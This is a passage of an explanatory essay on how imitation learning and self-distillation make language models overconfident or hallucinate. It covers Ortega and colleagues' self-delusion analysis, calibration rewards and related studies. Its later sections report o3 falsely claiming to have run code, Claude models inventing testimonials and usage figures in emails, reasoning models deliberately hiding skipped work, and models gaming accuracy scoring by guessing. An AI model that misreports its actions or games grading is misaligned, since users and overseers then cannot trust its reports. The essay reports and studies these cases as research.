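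Cloning strings that the teacher had written itself would have worked. Half would be all zeros and half all ones, so the imitator would learn to choose the first bit at random and repeat it, which would succeed every time. It would lose one bit of information at the first position and none after that, because it can tell from the first bit which bit the teacher is using. In the student's own attempts, the earlier bits give no information about the final one. The failure therefore depends on where the teacher's advice is applied, not just on the teacher's private information.

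The opposite happened in the button task, where cloning failed and training on the imitator's own attempts worked. In that task, the signals gave the imitator information about the correct button no matter which one it pressed. In the string task, the student's attempts contain no information about the bit the teacher will recommend.

Cloning succeeds in the string task only because either string is acceptable. If the string had to match a coin that only the teacher could see, the imitator would still write a consistent string, but it would be wrong half the time. The doctor's imitator is in the same position, because a fluent and consistent record is useless if it doesn't match the patient.

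Hossain and colleagues found that where the teacher's advice is applied also matters for real models. They had the student make eight attempts at each problem and trained it only on the shortest correct one. The teacher usually saw one of the student's attempts that hadn't reached a correct answer, rather than the solution. The three model sizes gained 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points. Some of this may come from the answer check, which identifies the attempts worth learning from. But reinforcement learning with the same check gained only 0.60, 0.60 and 0.23 points, so the check alone doesn't explain the improvement.

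Feng and colleagues instead trained the teacher, rewarding it for reaching correct answers while staying close to what the student might write. Over three training runs with a 1.7B model, their student scored 5.6 points higher on average than one trained by standard self-distillation.

### Learning the confidence without the knowledge

Averaging removes only the parts of a teacher's behaviour that vary with its private information. If the teacher writes briskly and confidently whichever solution it has read, the average is also brisk and confident, and the student can copy that style.

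Kim, Luo and colleagues found signs of this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). They gave a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong, and counted how often its answers used ten words that tend to express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 of these words, and 30% were correct. When it could read a full solution, including the reasoning, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 of these words, and 98% were correct.

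They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with access to a solution. The table shows the model's scores on four sets of maths problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with a solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

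Every answer in both training sets was correct, but training on the answers written with access to a solution cut the AIME 2024 score by more than half. Those answers resemble much published mathematics, which is written by people who already know how the argument ends. But these answers were also shorter, at roughly 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing uncertainty from the effect of removing working.

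Self-distillation on the student's own attempts did similar damage, lowering AIME 2024 scores by about 41% for the 7B model, by 12% for Qwen3-8B and by 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised the 7B model's score from 54.7 to 56.0. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty slightly reduced the decline from self-distillation but didn't prevent it.

Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by penalising the ten words during reinforcement learning. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though its performance fell less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing the words does some harm, but it doesn't show that expressing doubt is useful in itself. A model that writes "wait" or "check" often goes on to check something, and the penalty probably discouraged the checking as well.

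The harm also depends on how varied the problems are. Earlier work had found that the same kind of training made models more accurate and more concise in chemistry, where 2,400 questions fell into only six types. Kim and colleagues varied the number of maths problems in training and found that models trained by self-distillation learned up to 128 problems quickly, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, they fell behind models trained by reinforcement learning, even on the training problems. A model may not need to hesitate over a few kinds of problem it has practised, but it does need to when it meets a new kind.

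### What researchers still dispute

Researchers disagree about whether self-distillation helps with mathematics. At 1.7B parameters, Hossain and colleagues measured a gain of about 3 points and Feng and colleagues a gain of about 4, while Kim and colleagues measured the 46% fall. The training set-ups differ a lot. Kim and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on whole answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The original version of self-distillation trains a small set of added weights on the first 1,024 tokens, and lets only the teacher use a long-reasoning mode. When Kim and colleagues tried that version, the 1.7B model improved at first and then got steadily worse, so part of the disagreement may be due to when training stops.

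The studies also disagree about whether students become more or less certain. Hossain and colleagues found that the spread of the student's next-token probabilities reached 0.70 under standard self-distillation, compared with 0.49 under their own method. They attribute the higher spread to averaging over solutions the student can't see. Kim and colleagues saw the spread fall from 0.378 to 0.248 in their 7B model. The averaging result is consistent with both findings, because it implies that the best student is on average at least as uncertain as its teacher, but a student can still become more certain than it was before if the teacher is very confident.

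The choice of privileged information also matters, but there is no settled rule for making it. Robert and Qader suggest that privileged information does more harm the more directly it gives away the solution, because the teacher then favours words that follow from that solution and discourages deliberation. They add that no study has yet tested this as a prediction. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which the same information harmed models trained to reason at length but helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

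A model's average score can also rise even as it solves fewer problems across repeated attempts. Robert and Qader describe a study in which self-distillation raised the share of problems an 8B model solved in a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Many of these differences are small compared with the noise. An AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points. Robert and Qader report that two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. Averaging over several attempts and competitions, as Hossain and colleagues did, reduces the noise. Noise is less of a concern for the largest falls Kim and colleagues found, which also appeared in several models.

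## When a model treats its own words as evidence

An imitator that can't see what the expert saw has to guess, and it then predicts the next words from text that includes its guess. In its training data, the words in that position came from someone who had the missing information. *Self-delusion* is the mistake of treating one's own guess as evidence, as though an informed expert had written it. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When the customer asks again, the chatbot says cheeseburgers.

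### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. θ is the box with the prize, a is the box someone opens, and o is what they find. The recordings show a and o but not θ.

A model that has learned these recordings perfectly gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty. It is right every time, because by Bayes' rule

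P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

When the model chooses, it has no information about which box holds the prize, so it samples from its prediction of the expert and opens each box with equal probability. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the true chance is one half.

The expert doesn't have to be infallible. If the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, then

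P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9

If the model chose 100 boxes itself, it would predict 90 prizes and find about 50. Its overconfidence would increase with the reliability of the expert it imitates, and an expert who was only guessing would cause no delusion.

More recordings wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone could without seeing θ. Ortega and colleagues say the problem is unrelated to observational confounding, in which a model picks up a misleading pattern in what it observes. That is how the brake-light imitator learned the wrong rule for braking even though it could see the pedestrian. The model with the boxes has learned the right rule about the expert but applies it to itself.

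### What the do-operator changes

The expert's choice is evidence of the prize's location because the location caused that choice, but nothing connects the location to the model's choice. The *do-operator*, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, expresses this difference. Writing do(*a*) instead of *a* deletes every arrow leading into *a* in the causal diagram and keeps the arrows leading out.

In the formula, P(a | θ) gives way to a probability Q(a) that doesn't depend on θ and therefore cancels:

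P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ Q(a) P(θ′) = P(θ) = ½

The arrow from a to o is still there, because which box the model opens does affect what it finds:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The answer is the same for the expert who is right 90% of the time, whose reliability no longer comes into it.

The recordings alone don't show which formula to use. Suppose a stagehand waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. The arrow now runs from a to θ, and a model that picks box 1 is right to expect a prize there. Some writing works like this. When a model writes that the traitor in its story is called Anna, writing it makes it true, so the model should keep using that name.

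The two formulas also agree when θ is visible, since P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)). Rich observations often reveal θ, so Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible in many domains.

### Several guesses in a row

In a longer interaction, a model should treat everything that came from outside as evidence and everything it did itself as an intervention. It should therefore choose its next action from

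P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

After one action and one outcome, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence from the choice itself. The action still appears in the last factor, because what an outcome shows depends on what the model did to get it.

Ortega and colleagues tried both on a row of five slot machines, the original of the five-button task that Swamy and colleagues later studied. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with machine 3 and wins nothing:

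| | Own choice as evidence | Own choice as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for machine 3 being best | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Weight for each other machine | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Probability that machine 3 is best | 33% | 8% |

Before playing, the model gave machine 3 a probability of 20%. If it counts its own choice as evidence, losing makes it more confident in the machine.

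A model that uses the correct update can act by drawing one hypothesis about θ at random, in proportion to its current probability, and doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It then updates only on the outcome. This is *Thompson sampling*, an established method for balancing exploration against reward. It follows from imitating the expert correctly, because drawing θ and then an action gives each action the same probability as averaging the expert's behaviour over θ. The model explores because it is uncertain, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's.

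The paper reports three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds of one run and never played the best one. In another run it mostly played a different wrong machine, and in the remaining run it settled on the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and it played the best one in 14 of the 15 final rounds (the last five of each run). This is the paper's only experiment. Its six short runs are more a demonstration than a test, and the model was a set of known probabilities, not a trained network.

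### Training the distinction into a model

A trained network computes only the probabilities it learned, so nobody can simply apply the do-operator to it afterwards. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training the network with two kinds of error signal.

The model plays the game itself, alongside an expert who knows θ. At each step it assigns a probability to every action, samples one and takes it. The expert then reveals the action ā they would have taken, and the model incurs a penalty of −log P(ā). This is the *counterfactual* signal, because it concerns an action the model may not have taken. Training then discards the expert's answer, and play continues from the model's own action. The outcome o provides the *factual* signal, a penalty of −log P(o).

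In the box example, the expert names box 1 half the time, whichever box the model picked, and the model finds a frog in its own box half the time. The model therefore learns the correct probability of one half for both events. The paper's proof extends this to longer games. The model chose every action in the history without seeing θ, so the actions themselves carry no information about θ. The best the model can do is therefore to match the expert's average behaviour given the outcomes so far.

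The method needs an expert who knows the hidden variable and can say what they would do in every situation the model reaches. Recordings can't replace that expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that recording. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left unsolved.

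With a language model, any token might come from the user or from the model, so the model would have to learn each token in two versions, one as evidence and one as an intervention. With only two symbols, this increases the number of possible histories of length three from 8 to 64. If developers instead add a model's output to its training data as ordinary text, training will confirm the model's delusions.

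Ortega and colleagues proved that counterfactual teaching works but didn't test it. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to an older algorithm in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts, so their results with a similar algorithm on simulated robots indirectly support it.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a partial fix that doesn't need an expert. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts open a padlock by flipping 15 switches. The correct settings of five switches change from game to game, and only the expert knows them. The other ten settings never change. In the recordings, the padlock always opens once the expert has finished, so the model learned to expect its own attempts to succeed too. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelled with the real results.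 This reduced the mismatch between its predictions of success and the truth, measured by KL divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18.

It solved the padlock 17.1% of the time, about as often as before (16.3%). Training on real outcomes corrected the model's predictions without revealing the code. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the later training of AI assistants, which also uses the models' own outputs, may remove some delusions in the same way. Their tests used only simple games.

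### Working something out and guessing it

None of this means that a model should ignore what it has written. Suppose it has to calculate 17 × 24 + 92 and starts by writing 17 × 24 = 408. That follows from the question and would be true whoever wrote it, so the model can safely go on to 500. In general, if a step s is a function of the visible text x, then

P(θ | x, s) = P(θ | x)

The step says nothing new about anything hidden, so there is no false evidence in it. All it does is save computation.

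The doctor's record could contain both kinds of sentence. "No silvery scale or pitted nails, so psoriasis is less likely" is a step the model can work out from the symptoms. "Microscopy showed no fungus" is a guess, because nobody prepared a slide. If the model then recommends a steroid because of that sentence, it is relying on a test result it made up.

Mistakes in calculation fall in between. If the model writes 17 × 24 = 418, it may carry on to 510, because careful authors usually get such lines right and rely on them in what follows. But the question still contains what the model needs to find the error. The model has nothing to check the invented slide against, so it has to get an observation from outside or leave the matter unresolved.

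An earlier answer can also be legitimate evidence of work that the model no longer has. If the model took thousands of steps to work through a proof and kept only the conclusion, the conclusion is a useful sign of what those steps showed.

### Tests on language models

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. Then they asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The model had answered immediately, without doing any work it couldn't repeat, so seeing its first answer should have made no difference.

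When the model's earlier answer was hidden and it received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When it could see that answer, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. Across all trials, including some with advice supposedly from another model, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. On a very easy task where the researchers swapped in a wrong answer, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

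The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. This fits poorly with the self-delusion account, in which a model gives its own output the weight it should give only to someone else's. Here the model gave its own answer more weight than another model's. Kumaran and colleagues explain this as a bias towards consistency, which seems to fit better. But a similar-sized model is no better informed, so the experiment doesn't show how Gemma would have treated an answer from someone who had looked the city up.

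A model can also take its own output as evidence of what kind of author is writing. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so only a third of all winners started that way. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond. After a diamond, it would copy the winners who started the same way, and they all chose diamonds in the remaining rounds.

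Something similar may explain a result from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn, and planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier replies. They scored each turn only on whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The planted errors didn't make the sums harder, but models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more of them. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected. In human writing, someone who has made many mistakes will probably make more, so a model that predicts the most likely continuation will also make more mistakes after a record full of them.

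Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such decline, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the record.

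In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues looked for the problem in real conversations. Another model judged that GPT-5.2, released in 2025, had relied too heavily on earlier replies in 104 of 729 turns. In one example, a user asked for code for one method of plotting data and then for another, and the model carried over a setting that was wrong for the second. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in every case they retested, which suggests that the content of the replies caused it, not just the length of the conversation. But they retested only turns that the judge had already flagged, and some of those might not have shown the problem on a second attempt anyway. In many of the flagged turns, the model also ignored a new instruction, which isn't self-delusion in Ortega and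 colleagues' sense.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested something close to an invented observation. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that it had looked at the grid again and that its second choice was the correct move. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, it switched to the named move every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The control was a neutral sentence of similar form that named no move, so the model may have switched because of the claimed observation or simply because the sentence told it which move was correct.

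A model must be able to tell which words are its own before it can treat them as interventions. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models can do this after the training that turns them into assistants. Each of five such models was more certain of the next token when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same questions. A model that had completed only the first phase of training, on general text, showed almost no difference. One of the five, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, could also report when someone else had written the start of its answer.

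But a model may recognise its own text without discounting it as evidence. Greater certainty about the next token is reasonable if the model is predicting what it will say but a mistake if it is predicting what is true, and the measurements don't distinguish between the two. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts, and they don't know whether the recognition persists in long agent transcripts, where a model's own words alternate with files and tool results.

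## Confident claims in language models about things never observed

In the 2021 post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that imitation was already causing *hallucinations*, or plausible false statements, in OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gao noted that people who know something don't stop to ask about it. A model that learns from their writing copies both what they say and how seldom they ask.

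Suppose a secretary who has worked for a client for years needs to check a detail in 5 requests out of 100. A model trained on the secretary's messages will also ask about 5 times, even if it lacks a necessary detail in 40 of the requests. In at least 35 of those 40, it will fill in a plausible detail and continue as if it had looked it up. Developers could in theory prevent this by giving the model everything the secretary knew. Gao thought this impractical, because so much of what people know about a task is implicit.

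Even a model with the same information as the writer can go wrong if it is worse at working things out, as the imitator did when it copied an expert's sparing use of a calculator. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which a person can see at a glance from the question alone. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. V3 had difficulty partly because models read text in tokens, not letters.

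A model can also have more information than the person it imitates. It will then ask unnecessary questions and ignore the answers, so its decision is no better than the person's. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it could make a model look less capable than it is. The same model may be overconfident on subjects that the people it imitates knew well and underconfident on others.

### Why a model that sounds expert seldom corrects itself

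The training that turns a language model into an assistant may make the problem worse. The LessWrong post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* describes a hypothetical Princeton physics professor who writes that a certain method is the state of the art. A reader who has never heard of the method can infer that it is probably the best available, and can predict that the professor won't say a page later that they have just checked Wikipedia and the method is out of date. A language model predicts text better if it makes the same inferences, so it learns to make them everywhere.

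Developers then train the model to answer as an ideal expert would. Such an expert would catch mistakes before writing them down, so the text the model learns to imitate contains few corrections. When the model invents a fact, it continues as though the expert had supplied it, which is the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described.

The post adds that it is harder to train a model to write "I don't know" when it should than to sound expert. An annotator who knows the truth can write a good answer, but to decide when the model should write "I don't know", the annotator also has to find out what the model has learned.

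A commenter replied that OpenAI's o1 seemed to do better. In a sample of its reasoning, o1 began a sentence that needed a fact it had not worked out, then backed up and worked it out. This is an exception to the argument but consistent with its logic, because such models' reasoning isn't finished expert prose and doesn't have to look like it. Backing up worked because o1 could work out the missing fact, which it could not have done with the doctor's slide.

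### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

If imitating better-informed authors teaches a model to make things up, then fine-tuning it on facts it doesn't know should too. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they sampled 170 answers to each question and counted the fact as unknown if none was right.

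They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early, before the model had learned many of them. But after 50 passes through the data, a model trained only on unknown facts got 25.8% of new questions right, compared with 37.5% when training stopped early. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, its score fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The damage also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

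Lower accuracy is only indirect evidence that the model had learned to answer confidently without the relevant knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Some of the errors may therefore have been newly learned names given in response to unrelated questions.

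In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested imitation more directly by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the data so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model came to giving B and C a 50% chance each, whatever the right answer. Another copy, trained with the answers to unfamiliar questions split equally among all four letters, spread its guesses over all four.

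Kang and colleagues explain this as the best blind guess. A model that can't connect unfamiliar questions with their answers can still reduce its training loss L by learning one distribution that suits all of them:

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, and sᵢ is the target for example i. An imitator that can't see the slide learns the same kind of average.

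In a test with trivia questions, researchers trained a model on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions had been replaced with "I don't know". The less familiar a new question was, the more often the model then gave that reply. When they used the same number of "I don't know" answers but didn't match them to unfamiliar questions, the model's replies no longer depended on what it knew. Examples of writers admitting ignorance therefore help only if those writers are ignorant of the same things as the model.

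### Reports of things a model never did

A person who writes "I ran the script and it printed 17" has usually run the script, but a language model can learn to write the same sentence without being able to run anything.

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside the chat, and defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce proposed several explanations. The one most closely related to imitation is that pretrained models produce plausible text whether or not it is true. Developers may also have rewarded the model for correct answers regardless of how it reached them, or for agreeing with users, and may have trained it with a code tool that it lacked in these tests. The system also discarded the model's reasoning after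 each reply, so when users asked how it had got an answer, it had to invent an account, much as the shoppers did when asked about the stockings. Reports written by people are the obvious pattern for such an account.

OpenAI found that the released version of o3 made more claims than o1 when asked about people, and so produced both more accurate statements and more hallucinations.

Some false reports look like deliberate deception rather than innocent imitation. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when such requests are beyond a reasoning model's abilities, its reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception. If a model acknowledges in its reasoning that it skipped the work, it has that information when it writes its report and doesn't have to guess.

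Other cases look more like copying a genre. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes outreach emails in which Claude models claimed that many teachers were already using a product, and added made-up testimonials and usage figures. The only reasoning behind the figures was a note that growth metrics would "demonstrate relevance". People also include user numbers in such emails, but their products usually have some users. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails, so a model can write in this genre without inventing things.

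### Guessing as good exam technique

Kalai and colleagues argue instead that false statements arise from the statistics of pretraining and persist because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

To analyse pretraining, they use a language model to sort true statements from false ones. If there are |E| plausible false statements, they count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They apply this rule to a half-and-half mix of true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and random falsehoods. If the rule misclassifies a fraction err_iiv, the model's own rate of false statements is

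err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. For each person, one date is correct and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is small too. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the rule can do little better than random guessing, so err_iiv is close to ½. Nearly every date the model gives for such people is then wrong.

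"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a more practical estimate of a model's errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

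Rarity doesn't explain every case. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models have often invented book and article references, even though most real ones appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store lists of references.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would match the training text badly. Adding more admissions of ignorance to that text doesn't solve the problem, because pretraining teaches a model to admit ignorance as often as the writers did, and the writers were ignorant of different things than the model is. So Kalai and Gao largely agree about pretraining.

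Gao and Kalai et al. seem to disagree about reinforcement learning. Gao expected it to improve calibration, because an overconfident model earns less reward. But if a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

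Kalai and colleagues also reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The apparent conflict with the title of Gao's post arises because "calibrated" can describe either a model's predictions or its wording. The doctor's imitator was calibrated only in its predictions.

### What would separate the two accounts

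Both accounts predict that a pretrained model will state falsehoods, so finding some doesn't show which is right. But they predict different effects when developers change the training. If imitation sustains the behaviour, giving the model different answers to copy should change it, whereas if grading sustains it, a new scoring rule should be enough.

Kang and colleagues tried both on the same small model, and both worked. Besides relabelling the unfamiliar examples, they ran reinforcement learning with two scoring rules. Both rules gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, but the first also deducted 3 for declining to answer, while the second deducted nothing. A random guess among four options scores ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model moved towards random guesses under the first rule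 and towards declining under the second. Both mechanisms are therefore probably at work in larger models, but how much each contributes is unknown.

False reports of actions would be a better test than trivia of why language models make confident claims about things they never observed. If a model reports the result of a script it never ran, the error can't be explained by the result being rare in the training data, because no document could have contained it. Researchers could count these reports in a model after pretraining alone, and again after reinforcement learning with and without a penalty for them. A high count after pretraining would suggest imitation, and a rise after reinforcement learning without the penalty would suggest that the rewards encourage false reports.

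Finding that a model declines questions it can answer would also be informative, because imitating people who know less than the model would produce this behaviour, while accuracy tests never reward it.

### Training a model to say how sure it is

An obvious remedy is to change the reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a threshold t with each maths problem. A right answer scored 1 point, declining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering breaks even at a 75% chance of being right. The method failed because the threshold had little effect on the trained model, which declined too often even when wrong answers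 carried no penalty.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence p along with each answer, with the reward

R = 2pc − p²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by saying 70%, and only 0.40 by claiming certainty.

Researchers measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when a model withheld the answers it was unsure of. On a hard maths test, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model, which had been trained on that kind of problem, was better at telling which of its own answers to withhold, though not necessarily better at maths. The skill also carried over to the factual questions in SimpleQA, where the small model's calibration error was about as low as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the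 answers.

This reward depends on checking the final answer, so a model that invented a test run on the way to a correct result would still be rewarded. Gao had also warned that models exploit flaws in reward functions. Developers often limit this by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but the usual penalty discourages improvements in calibration as much as any other change. Gao suggested looking for a penalty that is small when a model corrects its confidence and large when it changes in other ways.

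Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain, though it may then give fewer correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of a training set "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for a model that answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%.

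Retrieval, in which a model looks things up before answering, supplies the missing fact, but it can't help with a birthday that nobody has published. It can even cause hallucinations if another model is trained on the resulting text. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues, who found that a model fine-tuned on text from a system with retrieval became less factual than one fine-tuned on text from a system without it. The first model had learned to imitate text that relied on retrieval, which it didn't have.

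### How recent models do

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA without any instructions about guessing. They also tried having the model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the percentage of wrong answers was calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
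|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. When they did, the check raised every model's score. Without the check, the models remained overconfident even when the question stated the rule. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

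Models vary more on questions about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they didn't recognise one. They classified the species in 33.6% of cases. The rate was 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, but only 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, and 2.5% for GPT-5 itself, so a model evidently doesn't need much knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar name.

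Greater ability doesn't guarantee that a model will decline questions it can't answer, either. The blog Live in the Future gives secondhand hallucination rates for models from earlier in 2026 on a factual test called AA-Omniscience: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also got 57% of the questions right, so the 86% must be a share of the rest. It answered most of those wrongly when it could have declined, although it ranked highest of the three on a general index of ability.

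## Putting the missing steps back into training data

Developers can try to restore the reasoning that authors leave out. They can record an expert's thoughts while the expert works, or have a model infer them later from the finished text. Recordings are scarce, but they can show the steps that led to the result. A model could easily infer thoughts for text across the whole web, though these may be plausible without matching what the author thought.

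### Recording thoughts along with actions

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an imitator on an expert's thoughts as well as its actions. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world of nine rooms where an agent has to follow instructions such as finding a particular box. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it and can't see through walls or closed doors.

BabyAI comes with a hand-written program that can solve any level. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal states into short phrases, such as "open red door to explore", and collected a million runs. Each step of a run consisted of an observation oₜ, a thought thₜ and an action aₜ. One part of their imitator writes a thought, and another part reads the thought and chooses an action. With m for the instruction, training minimises

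Σₜ [ −α log p(thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, th₁…thₜ₋₁) − log p(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thₜ) ]

The second term is behavioural cloning, except that the action also depends on a thought. The first term trains the imitator to predict the thoughts in the same way, and α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count.

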